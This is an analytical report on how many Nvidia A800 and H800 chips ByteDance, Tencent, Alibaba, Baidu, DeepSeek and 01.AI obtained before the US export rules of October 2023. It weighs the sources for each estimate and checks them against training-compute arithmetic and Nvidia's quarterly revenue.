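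If the chips were A800s, their slower NVLink did not stop ByteDance from using them well. Its engineers split each layer of the model among the eight chips of one server, the arrangement that puts the most traffic on NVLink. They then broke the large multiplications into small pieces, so that a chip could exchange data for one piece while it calculated another. They hid much of the traffic between servers in a similar way. But Jiang and colleagues did not run the same job on both A100s and A800s, so their results can't show how much the slower links reduced training speed.

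The 12,288 chips were in productive use. In one run, ByteDance trained a model with hundreds of billions of parameters for several weeks, and the software repaired and restarted the job more than 100 times after failures. ByteDance also had several other clusters, whose sizes the team did not give, so 12,288 is a minimum for the whole company. This is consistent with the FT report Li relayed in August 2023, that ByteDance had at least 10,000 Nvidia GPUs.

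The 12,288 chips are about an eighth of the 100,000 in the LatePost report, and at $10,000 each they would have cost $123 million. The rest could consist of chips in other clusters, chips used for other work such as recommending videos, and chips that Nvidia had not yet delivered. No public source shows how many chips were in each group.

ByteDance was also building large clusters with Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H800, as Nvidia increased production. This agrees with LatePost's account of H800s on order. In China the new chips would have had to be H800s, but Jiang and colleagues do not say where any cluster was, and ByteDance could have bought H100s for clusters outside China.

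### Tencent's H800 stockpile

Tencent was the most open of the four about the H800. On 14 April 2023, less than a month after Nvidia confirmed that the chip existed, Tencent's cloud division announced a cluster built with H800s. Jiemian's *Tencent launches new HCC* repeats the company's claim that this was the most powerful cluster in China for large models. Tencent did not say how many chips the cluster contained.

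Tencent gave its own language model, Hunyuan, as an example of the speed. According to Pandaily's *Tencent Cloud Launches New High-Performance Computing Cluster*, Tencent had earlier cut the training time for a trillion-parameter version from 50 days to 11, and the new cluster would cut it to four. The four-day figure seems to have been a projection. Going from 11 days to four is a speed-up of 2.75 times, slightly less than the factor of 3.2 between the peak speeds of the H800 and the A800, so the newer chips could account for all of it even if Tencent used the same number of chips.

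Tencent's H800 cluster has a bandwidth of 3.2 terabits per second between servers, according to Tencent Cloud's *Release Notes*. Yicai Global's *Tencent Debuts Pepped-Up Computing Cluster to Help With AI Push* gives the figure in terabytes, which makes it eight times too high. Split among eight chips, the bandwidth is 50 GB/s per chip, the same as in a typical H100 server. The cluster's H800s therefore have slower links inside each server but full-speed links between servers.

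The release notes also show that the announcement came well before customers could use the chips. Tencent began offering A800 servers for rent as a beta test in April 2023 and H800 servers in August. It may have been using H800s for its own work in the meantime, and Nvidia had said in March that Tencent's cloud division already had some. But the April launch event is poor evidence that Tencent had large numbers of them by then.

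#### What Martin Lau told investors

By November Tencent evidently had many more. On its results call on 15 November 2023, an analyst asked how the new US rule would affect its AI plans. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, replied that the company had one of the largest stocks of AI chips in China and had been the first to order the H800. He said it had enough chips to develop Hunyuan for "at least a couple more generations", according to the transcript in Alpha Spread's *Tencent Holdings Ltd*.

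Lau's statement is better evidence of possession than any of the order reports, because he is a named executive speaking on the record about chips Tencent already had. Bloomberg (2023) described the chips as a stockpile. But Lau gave no number, and "a couple more generations" is hard to turn into one. Training does not use chips up, so Tencent could train any number of models of Hunyuan's existing size on the same cluster, and would run short only if each new model needed a lot more arithmetic than the last. Lau did not say how much more he expected. The next Hunyuan was to be a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only some of the model's parameters for each piece of text, so a bigger model need not require proportionally more arithmetic.

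In the third quarter of 2023, Tencent reported operating capital expenditure of 6.6 billion yuan (about $900 million), more than five times as much as a year earlier, and attributed the increase to GPUs and servers. At 250,000 yuan for an H800 with its share of a server, that would buy about 26,000 H800s. The actual number could be lower because some of the money went on ordinary servers, or higher because a customer of Tencent's size probably paid less per chip. The estimate also excludes anything Tencent bought in other quarters.

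Tencent still wanted more chips when Lau spoke. Its finance chief said on the same call that operating capital expenditure would again be about 3% to 3.5% of revenue in 2024, plus another 1% if the company could get more GPUs. At Tencent's revenue that autumn, the extra 1% would have been about 6 billion yuan a year.

Lau expected the shortage to appear first in the cloud business. *Tencent Says It Has Enough Chips to Develop AI Model* (Li, 2023) quotes him as saying that the ban affected "our ability to resell (use of) these AI chips" to cloud customers. A company with a fixed stock of chips has to choose between using them for its own models and renting them to customers. Tencent planned to keep its best chips for training and move inference, the work of answering users' queries, to slower ones. *Tencent says has Nvidia AI chip stockpile but seeking to buy domestic* (Ye, 2023) reported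 that the company would also look for Chinese suppliers of training chips.

The warning proved right in November 2025, when Lau told investors that a shortage of AI chips was limiting Tencent's cloud growth and that the company put its own needs ahead of renting chips out (Mo and Goh, *China's Tencent says chip shortage curbs cloud growth despite strong Q3 results*). US export rules had changed several more times by then, so the October 2023 rule was only one cause of the shortage.

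### Alibaba's cloud and the cancelled spin-off

An Alibaba Cloud employee told LatePost that Alibaba had acquired at least tens of thousands of Nvidia chips in 2018 and 2019, including the V100 and the T4, a smaller chip suited to inference. About a tenth went to Alibaba's research institute, the Damo Academy, which used them for M6, a trillion-parameter model it released in 2021. The rest presumably served Alibaba's products and its cloud customers.

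The H800 was also mainly a chip for the cloud business. When Nvidia confirmed it in March 2023, Jensen Huang suggested that Chinese start-ups building language models would get access to Nvidia's technology through the clouds of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, as quoted in Asia Financial's *Nvidia Tweaks Another Flagship AI Chip for Export to China*. By August, Alibaba had received thousands of H800s, according to the FT's unnamed sources. The press at the time gave no other figure for Alibaba's deliveries, and this one is imprecise.

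Alibaba's own statements were about the chips it would no longer be able to buy. In May 2023 it had announced that it would turn its cloud division, the Cloud Intelligence Group, into a separate listed company within a year. On 16 November, the day after Lau spoke, it dropped the plan, and its share price fell sharply. Alibaba said in a statement, quoted in Gulf News' *Alibaba calls off cloud spin-off in major blow to overhaul effort*, that the expanded US restrictions had "created uncertainties for the prospects" of the division and that a full spin-off might no longer increase shareholder value. TechNode (2023) reported that Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, gave the same reason.

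Alibaba also warned that the rule might harm the division's ability "to perform under existing contracts" (Fortune, 2023). This suggests that it had already promised customers computing power that it expected to provide with future chip deliveries. Alibaba did not disclose how much computing power the contracts covered, or whether they involved A800s and H800s.

Alibaba was more alarmed than Lau had been a day earlier, but they were mostly talking about different uses of the chips. A stock large enough to train a company's own model can be much too small for a rental business. Lau was calm about training Tencent's model but worried about renting chips to others, and Alibaba was about to sell investors a company whose main business was renting out computers.

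Some analysts doubted the chip rule was the whole explanation. Morningstar was surprised by the decision and thought Alibaba would already have planned for such a ban. The timing partly supports this. Alibaba announced the spin-off before the press first reported a coming ban, but kept to the plan for more than four months after those reports.

Alibaba had other reasons to hesitate over the spin-off. The cloud division's revenue grew by only 2%, to $3.79 billion, in the quarter that ended on 30 September, according to Constellation Research's *Alibaba hits brakes on cloud spin off plans*. The export rule can't have caused the weak growth, because BIS published it after the quarter ended. Alibaba had also replaced both its chief executive and the head of the cloud division in September. So the cancelled spin-off is good evidence that Alibaba expected to need more Nvidia chips than it had,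 but it doesn't help much in estimating how many it had.

### Baidu's reserves and its Huawei order

On 21 November, Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, made a statement much like Lau's. He told analysts that the restrictions would have limited impact in the near term because Baidu had a "substantial reserve of AI chips" with which it could keep improving its chatbot, Ernie Bot, "for the next year or 2" (transcript in Statementdog's *百度 (BIDU) 2023 Q3 法說會逐字稿*). South China Morning Post's *Baidu forecasts AI revenue growth and limited short-term impact* shortened this to enough chips "for the next two years", which gives only the upper end of Li's range.

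Li gave no number and did not name the chips. The reserve may have included chips other than A800s and H800s, since Baidu had trained its language model mainly on A100s, which it could import freely until August 2022. Baidu also designed its own AI chips, called Kunlun. It had released Ernie 4, its most advanced model, in mid-October, and Li said the chips in hand had been enough for that. Li was less confident about the longer term, and said that difficulty in getting the most advanced chips would inevitably affect the pace of AI development in China.

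Baidu had a commercial interest in sounding well supplied. Li argued on the same call that the export restrictions would discourage other companies from training their own models and that these companies would pay to use Ernie instead. Li added that some of Baidu's rivals had invested in AI start-ups and then sold them computing power, which Baidu had not done. If so, Baidu had fewer outside customers waiting for chips than Alibaba or Tencent did, and a reserve of the same size would last Baidu longer.

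#### Sixteen hundred chips from Huawei

Baidu had also begun preparing to do without Nvidia. In August 2023, the month of the FT story, it ordered 1,600 Ascend 910B chips from Huawei for 200 servers, according to a source in *Baidu placed AI chip order from Huawei in shift away from Nvidia*, a Reuters report carried by The Financial Express. Huawei had delivered about 1,000 of the chips by October. A second source valued the order at about 450 million yuan ($62 million) and said Huawei would deliver the rest by the end of the year. The sources did not want to be named because the deal was confidential, and neither company replied to Reuters.

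Baidu was not previously known to buy AI chips from Huawei, and its order of 1,600 910B chips was tiny next to its usual purchases from Nvidia. Huawei had developed the 910B as an alternative to Nvidia's A100. Even if the chip had fully matched the A100, the order would have added only about 500 H100-equivalents. One source said Baidu placed the order in case it became unable to buy from Nvidia.

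The price makes that explanation more believable. If the 450 million yuan covered the servers as well as the chips, Baidu paid 2.25 million yuan for each eight-chip server. An H800 server had cost about 2 million yuan earlier in the year, and its chips were three times as fast as the A100. A buyer who cared only about computing power in 2023 would have had no reason to choose Huawei. But it made sense for Baidu to spend a small sum on learning to run its software on Huawei's chips while it could still import Nvidia's. That August, the two companies announced that they would make Ernie work better with Ascend chips.

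### The evidence for each company

The table sets the evidence out by company, with orders, deliveries and chips in use on separate rows.

| Company | Evidence | Quantity | Quality of the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Orders in 2023, partly delivered by June | Over $1 billion; about 100,000 chips, probably most of the A100 class | Weak: LatePost, with one unnamed person for the chip count |
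| ByteDance | Orders for 2024 | Almost 70,000 A800s | Moderate: two unnamed employees, in the FT |
| ByteDance | Chips in use in one training job | 12,288 A100s or A800s | Strong: its own engineers, in the paper by Jiang and colleagues; location not given |
| Tencent | H800 cluster announced in April 2023 | Not disclosed | Strong that it had H800s, weak on scale: company announcement |
| Tencent | H800s in stock in November 2023 | Not disclosed; enough for "a couple more generations" of Hunyuan | Strong that the stock was large: its president, on the record |
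| Alibaba | H800s delivered by August 2023 | "Thousands" | Moderate: unnamed people, in the FT |
| Alibaba | Expected shortage in its cloud business | Not disclosed | Strong that it wanted more chips, weak as the full reason for the cancelled spin-off: company statement |
| Baidu | AI chips of all kinds in stock in November 2023 | Not disclosed; enough for a year or two of work on Ernie | Moderate: its chief executive, on the record but vague about the chips |
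| Baidu | Huawei chips ordered in August 2023 | 1,600, of which about 1,000 had arrived by October | Moderate: two unnamed people, in a Reuters report |

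## Smaller buyers: DeepSeek and 01.AI

None of the four internet companies has said how many H800s it owned. DeepSeek, a much smaller AI developer in Hangzhou with about 150 employees in early 2025, has published a detailed account of training its best-known models on 2,048 H800s. The start-up 01.AI, another small company, borrowed money in 2023 to buy Nvidia chips while it still could. The FT's $5 billion figure excludes both companies' purchases.

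### DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that uses AI to trade. High-Flyer bought 10,000 A100s in 2021, before any US restriction on them, and spun DeepSeek off in May 2023, according to the SemiAnalysis consultancy's report *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025). The fund put at least $420 million into the new company, according to CyberScoop's summary of a congressional report.

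The H800 figures come from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which describes a language model with 671 billion parameters. V3 is a mixture of experts, the design Tencent planned for its next Hunyuan, and it uses only 37 billion of its parameters for any one token. Training took 2.788 million chip-hours. The main stage, in which the model learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of text, used 2.664 million of them. DeepSeek spent another 119,000 on teaching the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 on final tuning. On the full cluster, that comes to:

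`2,788,000 chip-hours ÷ 2,048 chips ≈ 1,361 hours ≈ 57 days`

DeepSeek calculated the cost as $5.576 million by multiplying the number of chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 per hour. The company wrote that this excluded earlier research and trial runs with different designs and data. Buying the cluster's 256 servers would have cost about $72 million, or thirteen times as much, at the early 2023 launch price of 2 million yuan per eight-chip server. Patel and colleagues put DeepSeek's hardware spending over its whole history at well over $500 million.

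The chip-hours are plausible for a model of this kind. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter for each token. Two of them, a multiplication and an addition, go into the model's prediction, and the other four into working out how the parameters should change. For V3 this gives:

`6 × 37 billion parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations`

That is about ten times the total for GPT-3. Averaged over the chip-hours of the main stage, it comes to 343 trillion operations per second per chip, or 35% of the H800's peak on 16-bit numbers. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), written by DeepSeek engineers, reports a slightly higher speed of 385 trillion. Its count includes the arithmetic that relates tokens to one another, which the rule of thumb leaves out.

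An outside estimate also comes close. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies a general formula for training compute to V3 and gets 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations and about 2.5 million chip-hours. So 2,048 H800s were enough for the final run, and there is no reason in these figures to suspect that DeepSeek used a larger, hidden cluster for it.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model similar in quality to V3, took 30.84 million hours on H100s, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). That is eleven times as many hours as V3 took, on a chip with faster links. Both companies trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens, and nearly all of the difference in hours comes from the design of the models. Llama uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, which takes 2,448 billion operations, compared with 250 billion for V3, by Zhao and colleagues' count.

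DeepSeek's H800s did slightly more arithmetic per chip-hour than Meta's H100s. The H800's slower links may still have slowed DeepSeek's training, since DeepSeek did most of its multiplication on 8-bit numbers, which the chip handles twice as fast as the 16-bit numbers Meta used.

In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading American models of 2024. Patel and colleagues noted that GPT-4o was seven months old when V3 was released, a long time in this field. Still, DeepSeek trained V3 on chips worth about 1.4% of the $5 billion reported by the FT. The cluster had just over half the computing power of the 12,288 chips in ByteDance's largest published job.

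### How DeepSeek worked around the slower links

An H800 can send 200 GB/s to the other chips in its server, less than half the H100's speed. The slower link is a problem for mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek's V3, which move a lot of data between chips. Most of V3's layers contain 256 experts, which are separate blocks of parameters, and use eight of them for each token. DeepSeek spread these experts over 64 chips in eight servers, so each of these layers has to send a token's data to the chips that hold its eight experts and then return the results. According to the V3 report, this traffic took about as long as the arithmetic, so chips that waited for it would have been idle about half the time.

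Zhao and colleagues began by avoiding the heaviest use of NVLink. ByteDance had split each layer among the eight chips of a server, but Zhao's team rejected this for training because it was inefficient on the H800. This left each chip with more data to hold, so the team saved memory elsewhere, for example by recalculating some intermediate results instead of storing them.

Next, DeepSeek limited each token to experts in at most four servers. One token's data takes up about 7 KB at 8 bits per number. If its eight experts sat in eight different servers, a chip would have to send eight copies over the network, or 56 KB, which takes 1.1 microseconds at 50 GB/s. With the limit, the chip sends one copy to each of at most four servers, which takes at most half as long. The chip that receives each copy passes it over NVLink to the neighbours that hold the experts.

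The network takes 0.56 microseconds to deliver the four copies, while NVLink takes about 0.35 microseconds to pass on eight at the 160 GB/s it reaches in practice. The two happen at the same time, so NVLink keeps up with the network despite its reduced speed. The network, which Nvidia had not slowed, was the bottleneck, so an H100's faster NVLink would not make the copies arrive any sooner.

The remaining traffic still took time, so DeepSeek had the chips calculate while data was travelling between them. It divided the model's layers among 16 groups of chips. Each batch of text passes through the groups in order to produce predictions, then back through them in reverse to work out the changes to the parameters. DeepSeek's scheduling method, DualPipe, feeds in batches from both ends at once, so a chip usually has one batch on its way forwards and another on its way back. The chip works on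 one batch while the data for the other travels.

DualPipe requires two copies of the parameters, which takes more memory, and it still leaves the chips idle some of the time. Zhao and colleagues measured about 20 seconds per training step, two of which the chips spent waiting for the pipeline to fill and empty.

DeepSeek set aside 20 of each H800's 132 processor blocks, about 15%, for communication, leaving 112 for the model's arithmetic. Those 20 blocks send tokens to the network, pass arriving tokens on over NVLink, and add up the results that come back from the experts. Zhao and colleagues urged chip designers to build separate hardware for this work.

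The V3 report says these methods let DeepSeek overlap nearly all of the traffic between experts with computation. DeepSeek did not train V3 on H100s for comparison, so no one knows exactly how much time the slower links still added. Some of the methods, such as the four-server limit, would have helped on H100s too.

Nvidia seems to have helped DeepSeek train more efficiently. In a 2026 letter to the Commerce Secretary, John Moolenaar, chairman of the US House Select Committee on China, wrote that Nvidia's records showed its staff doing so. But the two passages he quotes about training match DeepSeek's V3 report almost word for word. They don't show what Nvidia's staff contributed or independently confirm the figure of 2.788 million chip-hours.

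### The smaller runs for R1

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a version of V3 with further training in working through a problem step by step before answering. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, gave its training cost in a supplement when the journal Nature published their paper that September. An expanded version of the January preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), contains the same breakdown:

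| Step | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner (512 chips, about 198 hours) | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Preparing training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 (512 chips, about 80 hours) | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The total is about 5% of what V3 used. News reports put the cost of R1 at $294,000, but Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* explains that this is on top of the roughly $6 million for the underlying model. The engineers first tried their methods on a smaller model with 30 billion parameters, using A100s.

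MiniMax, another Chinese AI start-up, also used 512 H800s for this kind of training. Its M1 model took three weeks and about $530,000 of chip time, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026). MiniMax may have rented the chips from a cloud company rather than bought them.

### The dispute over DeepSeek's chips

DeepSeek's papers document two clusters, one with 2,048 H800s and an older one with about 10,000 A100s. Its engineers described the A100 cluster in a 2024 conference paper cited by the University of Virginia's NSDPI (2025). That paper predates the R1 supplement, which a Reuters story carried by CTV News described as the company's first acknowledgment that it owned A100s.

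DeepSeek said it was short of chips. Zhao and colleagues wrote that the network they built for V3 could in theory connect 16,384 chips, but "policy and regulatory constraints" had kept it to just over 2,000. Liang Wenfeng, who runs both DeepSeek and High-Flyer, had said that money was never the obstacle and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", as quoted in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*.

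Others thought DeepSeek had far more chips. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, the chief executive of the US company Scale AI, told CNBC that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s. heise's *DeepSeek* suggests that this was a misunderstood estimate for the whole Hopper generation, which also includes the H800 and the H20, a much slower chip that Nvidia designed for China after the October 2023 rule.

Patel and colleagues published such an estimate on 31 January. They believed DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Hopper chips, including around 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, and had many more H20s on order. High-Flyer and DeepSeek shared the chips, kept them in more than one place, and used them for trading, training and answering users' queries.

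Including High-Flyer's A100s, the total was 60,000. The table converts the breakdown in Tom's Hardware's *Lawmakers demand answers from Nvidia over suspected GPU diversions to China* to H100-equivalents and shows which chips a buyer in China could have imported legally before October 2023.

| Chip | SemiAnalysis's estimate | H100-equivalents | Legal to import before October 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|
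| A100 | 10,000 | about 3,200 | Yes, until 26 August 2022 |
| H800 | 10,000 | 10,000 | Yes, from its launch in early 2023 |
| H100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | Not without a US licence |
| H20 | 30,000 | about 4,500 | Not yet on sale |
| Total | 60,000 | about 28,000 | |

Half of the 60,000 chips are H20s, which contribute only about a sixth of the computing power. It is also unclear how many of the H20s DeepSeek had received by then and how many were still on order.

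The evidence for 10,000 H800s is weaker than the evidence for 2,048. Patel and colleagues introduce the 10,000 figure with "we believe" and cite no invoices, shipping records or named sources for it. If it is right, DeepSeek trained V3 on about a fifth of its H800s. That is possible, because Zhao and colleagues describe a limit of about 2,000 chips on one network, and High-Flyer could have used other H800s elsewhere. NSDPI called the reports of 50,000 Hopper chips unsubstantiated.

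Patel and colleagues also suspected that DeepSeek had left the computing power used for R1 out of the January preprint because it would show that the company had more chips than it had acknowledged. The figure DeepSeek published in September was small enough that a quarter of the V3 cluster could have done both R1 runs in twelve days. But it covers only those runs, and DeepSeek has not published how much computing power its unsuccessful experiments used.

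#### The House committee and Nvidia's replies

The 60,000 figure became better known in April 2025, when it appeared in a report by the House committee. The committee's summary, House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), says DeepSeek was reportedly developed using more than 60,000 Nvidia chips, which the company may have evaded US export controls to get. The number came from SemiAnalysis, according to Claims Journal (2025), so it does not confirm the January estimate. The committee also went further than its source, because Patel and colleagues had written about chips that DeepSeek and High-Flyer could use, not chips that had all gone into developing DeepSeek's models.

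The committee asked Nvidia about its sales to customers in 11 Asian countries, especially Malaysia and Singapore. Nvidia answered that it followed the government's directions "to the letter". It said its large reported revenue from Singapore reflected customers' billing addresses, often those of US companies' subsidiaries. According to Nvidia, the products went to places such as the United States and Taiwan, not China.

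In June, a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100s acquired after the export controls began. The official also said the company had tried to use shell companies to get around the controls, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI firm DeepSeek reportedly using shell companies*. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, not H100s. Asia Times reported that three other people told Reuters DeepSeek had obtained H100s after the ban, but far fewer than 50,000.

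Nvidia's reply and the official's claim could both be true. DeepSeek could have trained V3 and R1 on legal H800s while owning H100s that it used for something else. It could also have lawfully rented some H100s, since US rules did not bar Chinese companies from renting them in data centres abroad. SemiAnalysis's phrase "access to" would cover rented chips as well as smuggled ones.

The technology writer Ben Thompson, quoted by Willison (2025), argued that V3's design only made sense for a company limited to H800s, because with H100s DeepSeek would probably have used a bigger cluster and done far less work to save bandwidth. The decision not to split layers within a server supports this. The four-server limit is weaker support, since it saves traffic on a type of network that H100 servers also use. The argument is good evidence that DeepSeek designed V3 for H800s, but it doesn't show whether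 the company owned other chips.

Only the 10,000 H100s in the estimate, then, could involve illegal imports before 2025. DeepSeek did not need them to train V3 and R1. Nvidia said DeepSeek received its H800s before the restrictions took effect, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*, and no public evidence contradicts this. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) reports a later accusation, but it concerns a newer model and Blackwell chips, the generation after Hopper, and has no bearing on the 2023 purchases.

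### 01.AI's eighteen months of chips

Kai-Fu Lee, a computer scientist who had worked at Apple, Microsoft and Google, founded 01.AI in 2023 without a hedge fund behind it. That November, a few weeks after the ban, Lee told Bloomberg that 01.AI had begun stockpiling Nvidia chips earlier in the year and had borrowed money from his investment firm, Sinovation Ventures, to buy them. "We basically bet the farm and overspent our original bank account," Lee said in the version of the story published by The Edge Singapore.

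According to Nunwick (2023), in *Signal*, Lee said that the company had bought enough chips for about 18 months, which would have lasted until the spring of 2025. Silicon UK's *Chinese AI Start-Up Achieves $1bn Valuation In Eight Months* reports that Lee gave TechCrunch a range of 12 to 18 months. In January 2024, two months into that period, DigiTimes still wrote that the reserve would cover the next 18 months.

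Lee's 18 months, like Martin Lau's "couple more generations" at Tencent, is hard to convert into a number of chips. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI Firm Stockpiled 18 Months of Nvidia GPUs Before Export Ban* found the phrase unclear and guessed that Lee meant he had enough chips to train a planned schedule of models. Lee also had a reason to sound well supplied. 01.AI had just raised money at a valuation of more than $1 billion from investors including Alibaba's cloud division, according to South China Morning Post's *China start-up 01.AI hits US$1 billion valuation*.

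01.AI trained its 34-billion-parameter language model, Yi-34B, on about 3 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb used for V3, that takes about 6 × 10²³ operations, or two months on 1,000 A800s running at 40% of their peak. At the dealers' mid-2023 price of about $15,000 each, those chips would have cost $15 million. That is a small order compared with ByteDance's but a large one for a company in its first year, which makes Lee's story of borrowing believable. This estimate gives a rough idea of the scale, but not the number of chips 01.AI bought. Lee told TechCrunch that a very good team might get the work of 2,000 GPUs out of every 1,000, but this was an illustration, not a count of the company's chips.

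Lee did not name the models either. Since 01.AI did not exist before 2023, any data-centre chips it bought new and legally from Nvidia for use in China were almost certainly A800s or H800s. Fortune (2024) wrote that 01.AI had stockpiled Nvidia chips "like many Chinese companies" once a ban seemed likely, but did not name the others. In January 2024, 01.AI still had its reserve but was looking into Chinese chips, which would require it to rewrite some of its software.

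## Nvidia's deliveries in 2023 and the attempt to ship 2024 orders early

For most of 2023, Nvidia had orders for more AI chips than its suppliers could make, so large and small buyers in China competed for a limited supply. The number of chips that reached China depended on production and on how Nvidia divided it among its customers. Nvidia didn't report A800 and H800 sales separately, but it did report its Data Center revenue, which covers AI chips, servers and networking equipment, and told investors roughly what share of it came from China.

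### The packaging shortage

Nvidia designs its chips and pays other companies to make them. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the silicon for the A100 and H100 families, and the memory comes from Micron, SK Hynix and Samsung. Packaging, which joins the processor to its memory, was one of the main limits on production in 2023.

These processors read from memory at 2 to 3 terabytes per second, and an ordinary circuit board can't hold enough wires for that. So TSMC sets the processor and several stacks of memory chips side by side on a thin slab of silicon that contains thousands of very fine wires, then fixes the slab to a conventional base. It calls this packaging method CoWoS, for "chip on wafer on substrate". Nvidia can't ship more finished accelerators than the packaging lines can assemble, however many processors TSMC makes.

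On Nvidia's results call of 23 August 2023, the chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said the company had found additional packaging capacity and suppliers and expected supply to rise every quarter through the following year, but she would not say by how much. In MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Q2 2024 Earnings Call Transcript*, a Morgan Stanley analyst also says that some customers wanted several times as many chips as they were getting. Jensen Huang, the chief executive, did not dispute this and gave no estimate of the unfilled demand. He also said that packaging was only one of many steps. The eight-chip H100 unit that Nvidia sells to server makers has 35,000 parts, and testing it requires a supercomputer.

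The A800 and H800 needed this packaging too, so Chinese orders competed with American ones. Nvidia did not prioritize making the two chips in 2023 and planned to sell more of them in 2024, according to people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. World Trade Scanner's *Nvidia’s $5 Billion of China Orders in Limbo After Latest U.S. Curbs* reproduces the newspaper's story.

### What Nvidia sold to China in each quarter

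Nvidia's fiscal 2024 ran from 30 January 2023 to 28 January 2024, so its third quarter was August to October 2023. Legal deliveries of the A800 and H800 to China stopped on 23 October, six days before that quarter ended. The results up to October therefore include nearly everything Nvidia sold to China before the ban, and the next quarter's results show sales without the two chips.

A company normally records revenue when it delivers the goods, so these figures are a better guide to deliveries than any report of orders. But they are approximate, because the customer may be a server maker or distributor that has not yet passed the chips on.

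Nvidia (2023) reported Data Center revenue of $4.28 billion for the quarter to April 2023, a record at the time, and revenue more than doubled in the next quarter. It reached $18.4 billion in the quarter to January 2024, according to Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2024 Results*.

| Quarter ended | Data Center revenue | Share from China | Sales this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
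| 30 April 2023 | $4.28 billion | About 20–25%, with other affected destinations | $0.9–1.1 billion |
| 30 July 2023 | $10.32 billion | 20–25% | $2.1–2.6 billion |
| 29 October 2023 | $14.51 billion | About 20–25%, with other affected destinations | $2.9–3.6 billion |
| 28 January 2024 | $18.40 billion | Mid-single-digit percentage | About $0.9 billion, at 5% |

Kress's range of 20% to 25% covered different sales in August and November. In August it was for China alone and included networking equipment. In November she wrote in Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2023) that products now needing a licence, sold to China and other places affected by the new rule, such as Saudi Arabia and Vietnam, had "consistently" made up about 20% to 25% of Data Center revenue over the past few quarters. China's own share could have been a little lower.

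The annual figures make it possible to check this. China's share of Data Center revenue was 19% in fiscal 2023 and 14% in fiscal 2024, according to Nvidia's *2024 Annual Report*. Revenue for fiscal 2024 was $47.5 billion, so China accounted for about $6.65 billion. Subtracting the last quarter leaves the sales up to the end of October:

`$6.65 billion − $0.92 billion ≈ $5.7 billion`

That is about 20% of the $29.1 billion of Data Center revenue in those nine months. Because Nvidia rounded its percentages, the true share could be from 18% to 21%. The full-year share of 14% averages three quarters at about 20% with one at about 5%, so it does not indicate a gradual decline.

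According to the best-known order report, four internet companies had ordered 100,000 A800s for 2023, worth $1 billion. Those chips would make up less than a fifth of the $5.7 billion. The rest came from H800s, networking equipment, other Nvidia chips and sales to other customers.

### The October rush

BIS announced the new rule on 17 October 2023. In a filing that day, Nvidia (2023) told investors that the rule would take effect 30 days after publication and that the company expected no meaningful near-term effect on its results. The start date was 17 November, so Nvidia and its Chinese customers seemed to have a month in which deliveries would still be legal.

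The Wall Street Journal reported on 31 October, citing unnamed sources, that Nvidia had already delivered the AI chips that Chinese customers had ordered for 2023. The Journal also reported that after the US announced the rule, Nvidia stopped taking new orders from China for advanced AI chips and tried to deliver some of the 2024 orders before mid-November.

The US government ended the attempt on 23 October with a letter telling Nvidia that the licence requirement was "effective immediately" for its fastest data-centre chips, including the A800 and H800, as Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023) reported. Nvidia therefore had six days to ship goods that customers had already ordered. Companies usually get a few weeks to fill such orders, some of which are already paid for, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Govt Speeds Up Export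 Restrictions for Nvidia's GPUs* (2023).

Nvidia did not say why the government had brought the date forward, and the Commerce Department declined to comment to Reuters (2023). Officials probably wanted to prevent a last-minute surge of deliveries. That fits the Journal's account, but no official confirmed it.

#### How many chips got out early

No public source gives the number of A800s and H800s that Nvidia delivered ahead of schedule. The Journal's sources described a plan to rush deliveries and a letter that made further deliveries impossible, but they did not say how many chips, if any, Nvidia shipped in between.

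Nvidia's revenue gives a rough upper limit on the value of early deliveries. Any chips shipped early must have gone out by 23 October, so the revenue from them should be in the quarter that ended on 29 October. Kress's range of about 20% to 25% also applied to that quarter. Even if the share would otherwise have been only 20%, more than about $1 billion of early deliveries would have pushed it above 25%.

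The true figure is probably far below that. Nvidia's worldwide Data Center sales averaged $1.1 billion a week that quarter, so sending an extra $1 billion of chips to China in six days would have taken almost a week's worldwide supply, unless Nvidia had finished chips in stock. Kress also wrote that the new requirements had no meaningful effect on the quarter's revenue. She was mainly explaining why Nvidia had not lost sales, but a very large increase in early deliveries would have been hard to reconcile with that statement.

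### More than $5 billion of orders for 2024

The Journal's figure of more than $5 billion in Chinese orders for 2024 came from a single source. Nvidia would have to cancel the orders unless the Commerce Department granted licences.

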